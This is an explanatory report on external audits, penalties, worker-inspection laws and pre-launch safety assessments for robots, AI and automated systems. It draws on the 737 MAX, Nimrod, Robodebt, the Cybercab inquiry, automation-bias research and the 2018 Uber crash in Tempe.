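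Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The Standing General Order covers only crashes, so Waymo would not have had to report a taxi that drove down a closed lane without crashing.

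## The case for outside checks, penalties and worker representation

A company can act against its short-term interest, as Waymo did when it restricted its taxis' freeway driving before recalling them. Trade unions and many labour lawyers doubt that companies will keep doing so when the stakes are higher. An executive who approves releases can also weaken the release criteria, and a manager can transfer a worker who keeps stopping the production line. Engineers can loosen a robot's limits, and whoever set an alarm threshold can raise it. All these people work for the organisation that loses money when the control works. Supporters of outside checks conclude that organisations will ignore any internal control if they have a strong enough reason, so people who do not profit from the system must hold some of the power.

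Several groups could hold that power. Auditors can find out what is happening, and regulators can order a company to stop. Courts can award damages and make a company hand over documents. In most American states, an injured worker generally can't sue the employer but may sue the robot's manufacturer. Insurers can charge more for a dangerous site. Workers' representatives hear about problems early and are harder to punish than a single worker who complains. Information also has to get out of the company. A US Senate investigation, for example, revealed Amazon's internal studies of work pace and injuries.

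### Three kinds of audit

Companies use the word "independent" loosely, so it helps to ask who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who receives the report.

| Type of audit | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who receives the report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The company, which employs the auditor | Managers or the board | The auditor's career depends on the company |
| Commissioned | The company, which hires an outside firm | Usually the company, which may publish a summary | The firm wants to be hired again |
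| Independent | A regulator or another body that the company does not control | That body, and sometimes the public | The auditor knows the site less well and visits less often |

An internal auditor can walk round a warehouse every week and knows which gate sticks, so internal audits are good at finding faults that managers want to fix. They are much weaker when managers have chosen to tolerate a fault, as at NASA. A commissioned audit brings in an outsider, but the company still controls the contract, including what the auditor may look at.

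### What an auditor needs

Even an independent auditor can produce a worthless report. Suppose an auditor checks a warehouse where robots must stop before they reach anyone on foot. The company's safety case sets a separation distance of 1.71 metres.

The auditor needs the original logs, including every stop, scanner setting change and software update, because a company's summary leaves out whatever the company thought unimportant. The auditor also needs to choose at random which shifts to check. If workers bypass a gate on 5% of shifts, checking 20 random shifts gives a 64% chance of catching at least one bypass (1 − 0.95^20), and checking 60 gives about a 95% chance. If the company picks the shifts, the chance may be zero. A taped-down switch may not show up in the logs, so the auditor also has to visit unannounced and talk to the people who clean the machines.

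The next requirement is a standard specific enough for an auditor to tell when the company has failed it. An auditor can't measure whether "the robots operate safely around people". Under a rule that requires robots to start braking when a person is at least 1.71 metres away, a robot that starts at 1.4 metres has failed. New York City's law on hiring software lacks such a standard because it requires a yearly bias audit but sets no pass mark.

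An auditor's pay, including future fees from the same client, must not depend on the audit's result. An audit firm that charges $50,000 a year and hopes to keep a client for another nine years could lose $450,000 by displeasing that client. A regulator can remove most of this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund, an arrangement that researchers tested with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

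Finally, someone must have a duty to respond to the auditor's findings. Otherwise, the company can file the report without acting on it. For example, the warehouse manager might have 14 days to correct the braking distance or explain in writing why not, after which the finding goes to the regulator, who can close the aisle.

### What a broken rule costs

Penalties are meant to give companies a reason to act before an auditor arrives. The economist Gary Becker analysed punishment in 1968 as a price that a rational offender weighs against the gain. In its simplest form, the price is:

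expected penalty = probability of detection × size of penalty

Suppose a company is two weeks from launching a fleet of delivery robots when its engineers find that the robots brake late on wet pavements. A repair would delay the launch by three months and cost $10 million. If the company launches anyway, there is a 5% chance that the regulator will find out and fine it $1 million. The expected fine is $50,000, and the repair would cost 200 times as much.

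| Probability of detection | Fine | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 million | $50,000 |
| 100% | $1 million | $1 million |
| 5% | $200 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $10 million |

Better detection alone can't fix this, because a $1 million fine is a tenth of the cost of the delay, even if the company is sure to be caught. Raising the fine alone is difficult too. A start-up with $60 million can't pay a $200 million fine, so with a 5% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is at most $3 million, however large the fine. The regulator needs both a larger fine and a much better chance of catching the company.

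Real maximum fines vary widely. NHTSA's top fine for reporting violations is about $139 million. With a 5% chance of being fined, the expected penalty is about $7 million, which would still not outweigh the delay. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). A 5% chance of that fine gives an expected penalty of about €41 million. A regulator can also suspend a company's permit, as California did with Cruise in 2023, and the lost business may cost more than a fine.

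The sum leaves out a lot. Some executives would delay the launch because they don't want to hurt anyone, and an injury would also bring lawsuits and bad publicity. But the executive who decides may collect a bonus for launching on time and leave before the company pays the fine, which is the argument for penalizing individuals as well as companies. It also matters whether the regulator punishes unsafe launches or only injuries. If it acts only after an injury, a company that launches with bad brakes and happens to injure no one pays nothing.

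Insurers can charge for a danger before anyone is hurt, but only if they know about it. If late braking adds a 2% chance of a $5 million claim, the insurer should add about $100,000 to the premium. In an ordinary year, that is a useful incentive to improve the brakes, but it would not delay a launch worth $10 million.

### Inspection by unions in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales has gone further than most places in giving workers' representatives a way to find out. Its parliament passed a law in February 2026, which the state's workplace safety regulator, SafeWork NSW, summarises in *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. The law defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The original bill also listed software, but legislators removed it after complaints that it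 could cover email, as the law firm Mallesons explains in *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. The definition is still very broad, and arguably covers a spreadsheet that sorts a rota by formula.

Businesses in the state already had to keep workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable. The Act makes explicit that this duty covers risks from digital work systems. It also requires businesses to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the way a system allocates work does not put workers at risk. They must consider whether the system creates excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, unreasonable surveillance or unlawful discrimination.

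In the warehouse, this would require the company to consider the picking target as a safety risk, even though different departments usually handle targets and safety. A target that makes people run can make the robots' separation distance too short to protect them.

The most disputed part of the Act concerns entry permit holders, who are union officials with a permit from the state's Industrial Relations Commission. They could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach of safety law. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains that the new power is to require "reasonable assistance" from the business. This change is significant because an official learns almost nothing from just looking at a server. With assistance, the official could have an employee log in, show how the picking target has changed since March, and explain what the software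 does to workers who miss it.

The official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. A company that refuses to help faces a fine of up to A$66,770, and an individual up to A$13,310, but neither has to help if doing so would break another law. Either side can call in a SafeWork inspector or take a dispute to the Commission. A large company with embarrassing logs might prefer to pay such a small fine, so the rule's effectiveness depends largely on how quickly the Commission acts.

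Most of this is not yet in force. When the Act received assent on 18 February, only the provisions on preparing guidelines for union inspections began to apply. The law firm Holding Redlich reads the Act as allowing the government to bring in the employers' duties before the guidelines are ready, but SafeWork NSW says all the remaining provisions must wait until at least a month after it publishes the guidelines. In June it was still drafting them, with a public consultation of four to six weeks to follow. The state's opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next election, due in March 2027, so the inspection power may be repealed before unions have had much chance to use it.

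### The EU's rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people such as couriers and taxi drivers who get their jobs through an app. Only a human may decide to suspend a worker's account or dismiss the worker. The platform must give written reasons, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Such reviews can matter because some workers lose access to their accounts without having done anything wrong. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared.

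The Directive also requires checks on the system as a whole. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives' involvement. The staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it. They must also be protected from dismissal for doing so, a protection the AI Act's Article 14 does not provide. When the platform plans changes to its systems, workers' representatives may bring in an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

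The platform must assess whether its automated systems increase the risk of accidents, stress or physical strain, and take measures to prevent them. It may not use those systems to put undue pressure on workers. Suppose an app allows 12 minutes for a delivery that takes 15 if the courier stops at red lights. An assessment of the app should reveal that the limit is three minutes too short. A company that looks only at crashes may blame the couriers instead. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings.

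These safety rules protect only workers in an employment relationship. A genuinely self-employed courier can demand a human review but not the safety assessment. The Directive therefore presumes that anyone whose work a platform controls is an employee, unless the platform proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a European Commission estimate that companies wrongly classify one in five platform workers as self-employed. The Directive does not cover a warehouse worker with an ordinary employment contract, even if software assigns every task.

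Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, as Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by the day before the deadline, although Germany's upper house had called for one, according to Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) in *Employees without Employers*. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a national law puts it into effect, so most couriers in the EU can't yet enforce these rights against a platform.

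Governments also weigh penalties against the effort of complying. The EU's Court of Justice can fine a country for missing a deadline like this one, and last year it fined Germany €34 million for passing a whistleblower protection law late. That fine evidently wasn't enough to make Germany meet this deadline.

### What employers and developers say

Employers' first complaint is cost. Business NSW, which represents almost 50,000 businesses, argued in *Heavy-handed AI rules set to slug NSW business* (2026) that the law would burden hundreds of thousands of firms and that only state inspectors should be allowed to examine digital systems, noting that the state had just appointed 51 new inspectors. If each of them visited five businesses a week for 46 weeks a year, they would make 11,730 visits, so each of 200,000 businesses could expect a visit about once every 17 years. Unions can raise the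 chance of detecting breaches at little cost to the state. The Australian Council of Trade Unions argues in *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) that unions should be able to hold employers accountable when a regulator is unable or unwilling to prosecute.

A union official could use an inspection to gain leverage in a pay dispute. The New South Wales law limits this risk by requiring a suspected breach and making the power subject to guidelines. These limits seem reasonable, though they will be hard to judge until someone has used the power.

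Developers and employers also worry about trade secrets and private data. Business groups in New South Wales said that officials might see emails, payroll records and personnel files. An inspector often doesn't need these records, or even the source code. To find out whether software overloads warehouse pickers, the inspector can have the company run it on invented orders and count the tasks it gives each person per hour. When the inspector needs sensitive data, they can view it on the company's premises under a duty of confidentiality. Waymo called the number of times its cars ask for help a trade secret, but a regulator could check that number without showing it to competitors such as Zoox. Crash video is harder because it shows bystanders who never agreed to an inspection.

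The complaint about duplicated duties is partly right. Mallesons notes that many commentators think the general safety duty in New South Wales already covered algorithms, and the government said it wanted to put the matter "beyond doubt". Listing the four risks still helps, because companies then know what to examine. The law does not define "excessive or unreasonable", and the list would help more if it did. A national company also has a fair complaint if each state writes different rules. The Act requires the minister to review it if Australia's model safety laws come to cover the same matters.

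The strongest objection to outside checks is that they produce defensive paperwork. According to LSJ, the journal of the state's Law Society, compliance with the new law is likely to depend partly on whether a business can explain how its systems allocate work. A business can pay a consultant to write an excellent explanation without changing the picking target. Worse, engineers who know that a court may read their emails may stop writing warnings such as "the robots brake late in the rain", and the company's own monitoring depends on those warnings.

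Supporters reply that the law can treat honest reports more leniently than concealment. American aviation has done this since 1976. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the protection excludes accidents and crimes. A similar scheme for robots could protect the engineer who reports late braking. It could also protect the company if it reports the fault promptly and keeps the robots off wet pavements until it has repaired them. It should not protect a company that knowingly launches with the fault, which could otherwise avoid the fine by filing a report on launch day.

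## Do safety assessments survive a launch date?

People who want proof of safety before release assume that an organisation will accept an assessment's result even when it threatens the schedule. Official inquiries into an airliner, a military aircraft and a welfare system describe in unusual detail what happened to assessments that threatened a deadline or a budget. Like the disasters that Rasmussen studied, these cases are a biased sample, so they can show how assessments fail but not how often.

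### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) played a central part in both. The fullest history of MCAS is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote from company records and interviews.

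The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and different position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added MCAS to compensate. Two sensors on the fuselage measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, but MCAS used the reading from only one. If that reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. On the Indonesian flight it did so more than 20 times.

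In the original design, MCAS worked only at higher speeds and in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly at lower speeds when it was close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft's approval, Boeing's managers let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not reanalyse what would happen if something failed, so its safety work still described a much weaker system than the one it sold.

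Boeing also relied on pilots to react quickly. Federal guidance assumed they would respond within four seconds. In a November 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that the company told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airlines or their pilots, and no rule required it to.

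Several people at Boeing knew part of the problem. In December 2015 one employee asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor gave a faulty reading, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down at once. Both questioners were authorised representatives, Boeing employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf, but the 2016 concerns never reached the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the stronger MCAS he didn't know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had failed to counter it in the simulator.

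Boeing was racing to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Boeing also had a clear financial reason to avoid extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. In June 2013 Boeing staff noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. On the day in 2016 that managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official who agreed did not know about the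 change, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about the expansion, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded MCAS during test flights. But an international team of aviation authorities found that nobody had updated the certification plans or some of the safety documents to describe it. There is strong evidence that money affected how Boeing described MCAS, because employees wrote down their reasons. The evidence linking the schedule to the missing failure analysis is more circumstantial.

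The FAA could have demanded a new analysis, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected one safety analysis that covered MCAS because the analysis needed corrections, and at the same time authorized Boeing to approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March.

Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots switch it off by pulling back on the stick. This makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

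After the first crash, the FAA made a new assessment and found that the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years if nobody changed MCAS, according to Good Morning America. That is about one crash every three years. The FAA sent pilots an emergency directive but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

### The Nimrod

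On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) describes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* how fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

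The ministry had no launch date to meet, because Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years, but its budget was shrinking. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review of the accident. His later speech *Piper 25*, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, lists funding cuts and a major reorganisation between 2000 and 2005, followed by the decision to outsource the safety case. The contractors produced a great deal of paperwork in which they said the aircraft was safe.

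The review's main criticism, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, was that the people writing the safety case assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after three decades of successful flying, so the work became a "tick-box" exercise. Engineers who are already sure that an aircraft is safe are less likely to ask what happens if fuel leaks near a hot pipe. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the team took four years to produce the case after new regulations in 2002, and earlier incidents should have alerted people to the danger.

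A clean record proves little, by the same arithmetic that applies to driverless miles. If 20 aircraft fly for 30 years without such a fire, the upper bound on the fire rate is 3 divided by 600 aircraft-years, or one per 200 aircraft-years. At that rate, the fleet could still lose an aircraft every ten years.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. Fuel beside a hot pipe is the sort of hazard a safety case exists to find, even though investigators who know where a fire started can easily overestimate how obvious the risk was beforehand. The finding supports assessing systems before people rely on them. It also shows that an independent adviser is not enough if they share everyone else's assumption or don't look closely.

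The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009). It created an independent military airworthiness authority and adopted a new approach to safety cases.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest of the three cases in that officials went ahead even though the crucial assessment was right. That assessment was about the law, and the scheme controlled no machinery. Robodebt was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits and relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings evenly over a period. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no income, so the government demands money back.

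In 2014 Tenille Collins, an official in the Department of Human Services, worried that her department was putting the idea forward without testing it with policy or legal experts. Her director, Jason Ryman, agreed but felt he had no time to hold it back (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). That November, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation". A former director there told the Royal Commission that the advice was as definitive as any he had seen, SBS reported.

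LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed the written advice to Human Services at the time, though the department did raise its concerns in early 2015. In January 2015 a briefing told the human services minister that the law might have to change. The proposal that went forward as a budget measure that year reversed this position without explanation, according to Commission findings reproduced by the blog North Coast Voices. The Commission also found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, knew his department had advised that the law needed to change. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

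Once the robodebt scheme was running, officials had a reason to look for advice that supported it. In January 2017, Mark Gladman, a Human Services lawyer, told a colleague that the arguments for income averaging were "weak" and urged the department to consult the Australian Government Solicitor, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). In September, Social Services' lawyers sought advice to justify the averaging already in use, according to Neilson's *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (2023). The government eventually took more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people using a method that was inaccurate and unlawful.

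The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that when officials have taken legal advice on whether a budget proposal needs a change in the law, the proposal must state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. Ministers could still ignore a "no", but it would be written in the proposal they were considering.

### A deadline for American agencies

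The White House budget office, OMB, has tried to make assessments harder to ignore. Its memorandum M-25-21 gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards on "high-impact" AI or stop using it. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes this includes robots and vehicles whose movements could seriously injure someone. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. A reviewer who did not help develop the system must comment on the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

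An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard after deciding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt. The memorandum's section on high-impact AI doesn't provide for extensions.

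FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when the news site contacted 28 agencies.

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the required entries for 90 high-impact uses; moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them |
| Labor | Reported that it had paused or ended every use that fell short |
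| NASA | Reported that it had removed non-compliant uses; had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified two high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; another had not yet met all the requirements |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice and Homeland Security | Had published no update and did not answer |

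FedScoop found one waiver, in which the Department of Energy excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. No one has published a government-wide total, so outsiders can't tell whether waivers are rare or agencies have been slow to disclose them.

Reclassification may be a bigger loophole than waivers, because an agency that is late with its safeguards can comply immediately by reclassifying the use. The Department of Energy's two reclassified uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, and the department may well have been right that nobody bases important decisions on them. A completed entry is also weak evidence, since it shows only that somebody at Veterans Affairs described a test, not that the test was any good.

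### What the regulator is asking about the Cybercab

Car makers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards set by NHTSA, and the agency can check afterwards, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. The company that wants to launch a vehicle is therefore also responsible for certifying it.

Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a driverless taxi, in Austin on 3 September 2026. The car has no fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the process and technical data Tesla relied on to certify the car, including how far the certification depended on deciding that some standards did not apply to it.

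Tesla may have a reasonable argument. A rule about where a driver's mirror must go makes little sense in a car without a driver, and NHTSA is rewriting its standards on mirrors and brake pedals. But the existing rules stay in force until it finishes, and a manufacturer that can decide which rules apply can reduce the number it has to meet. Stan (2026) points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks conventional controls, instead petitioned NHTSA and received approval in July.

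In mid-September NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer questions under oath about the Cybercab's certification, with up to $139 million in penalties at stake (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). The deadline was first 30 September (dpa-AFX, 2026, *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification*) and later became 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla has answered all 21 questions, but that the public version of its reply contains no information. Tesla aims to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers*).

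NHTSA had announced no finding by early November, so the Cybercab is not yet an example of a launch date overriding a safety assessment. The inquiry also concerns only whether the vehicle meets equipment and performance standards written mostly for cars with drivers, and Tesla could meet all of them even if its software drives badly.

### Assessments that did hold something back

Zoox waited for a regulator's answer while a competitor prepared to launch without one. Veterans Affairs withdrew four uses of AI, at least on paper, and Labor and NASA reported stopping others. These are modest examples. Neither Labor nor NASA told FedScoop which uses it had stopped, and a hospital tool moved back to "pre-deployment" may soon be in use again without any changes.

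The best counter-example is the 737 MAX itself. When regulators grounded it in March 2019, many people expected a quick software fix, but eighteen months later it was still grounded and reviewers had found further safety problems. Boeing had far more money at stake than in 2016, since airlines could not fly the aircraft they had already bought. But this time Boeing could not decide for itself when the work was finished, and after two crashes that killed 346 people, no regulator wanted to approve the aircraft too soon. The case shows that an assessment can withstand heavy commercial pressure, though it should not take fatal crashes to make that possible.

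### What separates the failures from the successes

Some assessments might hold because they use criteria fixed in advance, are repeated when the system changes, and require sign-off from someone who doesn't answer to the people who want to launch.

| Case | Criteria fixed in advance | New assessment after a change | Independent signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX before the crashes | Yes | No new failure analysis | Largely no; the FAA delegated most of the work to Boeing |
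| 737 MAX after the grounding | Yes | Yes | Yes, regulators |
| Nimrod | Weak; the authors assumed the answer | The new safety case missed old dangers | An independent adviser, who did not prevent the failure |
| Robodebt | Yes, the law | No explanation for the reversed legal position | No |
| Agencies under M-25-21 | A list of safeguards, but few pass marks | Required after significant changes | A separate reviewer, but inside the same agency |
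| Cybercab | Yes, though Tesla decides which standards apply | Not yet known | No |

Fixed criteria did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing's own requirements stated that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive, but in both crashes it did. A criterion protects people only if somebody checks the final design against it, so reassessment after a change is especially important for software that a developer updates every few weeks. Robodebt's lawyers gave a correct answer, and a second assessment would probably have given the same one, but they needed someone with the power to refuse approval. An independent signatory looks like the most important of the three features, because that person can insist on the other two, though six cases chosen because they are well documented can't establish that.

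A register of every release review, including the uneventful ones, would provide better evidence. It would record each system's planned launch date, the criteria, the reviewer's first recommendation, any later change to the system or the criteria, who signed, and any harm that followed. M-25-21 already requires agencies to document most of their reviews and publish their waivers, so adding the launch date and the first recommendation would take little work.

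Suppose the register held 200 reviews, half of them done less than a month before launch. Reviewers rejected five systems in that half and 20 in the other. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. Reviewers may have given way to pressure, or developers may already have fixed most of the faults in systems that were about to launch. Injury rates after release would help to distinguish these explanations. If reviewers gave way to pressure, the systems they passed in the last month before launch should injure more people per hour of use than those they passed earlier.

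A regulator could also run an experiment in which it randomly splits reviewers into two groups, gives both the same seriously flawed safety case, and tells only one group that the launch is in ten days. If that group approved the system more often, the date would be the reason. The experiment would probably understate the effect of a real launch date, since none of the reviewers would have a boss waiting for the answer.

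## Do people catch a machine's errors when time is short?

Someone supervising a running machine may have only seconds to catch a mistake, whereas someone reviewing a safety case usually has days. Psychologists have tested since the 1990s whether people notice when a machine is wrong, as supporters of human oversight expect them to. The results are mostly discouraging, even for experts under little time pressure.

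### Experiments with bad advice

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. The students had to track a target while watching gauges for readings that needed a response. Half of them had a computer aid that prompted them when such a reading appeared. The researchers warned that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges never were. When the aid failed to flag a reading, students who had it missed the reading 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

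Experience helps people catch a machine's errors, but even experienced people miss many. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. After ten images with correct suggestions, the researchers gave wrong ones for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists graded 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

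Training people to use AI does not guarantee that they will catch its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of such training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given unaltered advice, even though both groups had more than twelve minutes per case.

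None of these studies shows how much worse people do with three seconds than with thirty, but they do show that more time alone won't solve the problem. The researchers also planted far more errors than a good product makes, which probably made the errors easier to catch. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a fatal Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), summarises earlier research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. Improving a machine can therefore make its supervisor less useful.

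### When almost every alert is false

Some systems have the opposite problem and raise the alarm too often. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector flags 95% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 cases, it would flag 95 dangerous ones and 4,995 harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
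| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The detector classifies 95% of all cases correctly, but only 95 of its 5,090 alerts, about 2%, are real. Catching every dangerous case would barely raise that share. To make half the alerts real, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 20 harmless cases to about 1 in 1,050.

A reviewer who took 30 seconds per alert would work for 42 hours and spend only 48 minutes of that on real dangers. Someone who cancelled every alert without looking would be right 98% of the time. Few reviewers would do that deliberately, but people do adjust their responses to how often an alarm is genuine. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues with 138 students, about 90% responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were genuine.

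Even people who keep looking miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the reviewer in the example missed a quarter of the real alerts, the detector and the reviewer together would catch about 71 of the 100 dangerous cases, compared with the 95 that the detector alone had flagged.

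An organisation can't simply drop the reviewer, because it would then have to respond to 4,995 false alarms. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms, but it would usually miss more real dangers. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off with their test cars and made the car wait before responding.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph, with one operator behind the wheel. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the car hit her, using the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

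| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
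| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer round her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer, at 39 mph |

The woman died. The software had detected her in time but never identified that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Its designers also had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them.

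Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software didn't alert her when the pause began. By the time the alarm sounded, the car was less than 4 metres from the woman. The software was also designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a crash, so it did not brake hard to soften the impact.

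Uber disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had solved both problems and left Volvo's braking on.

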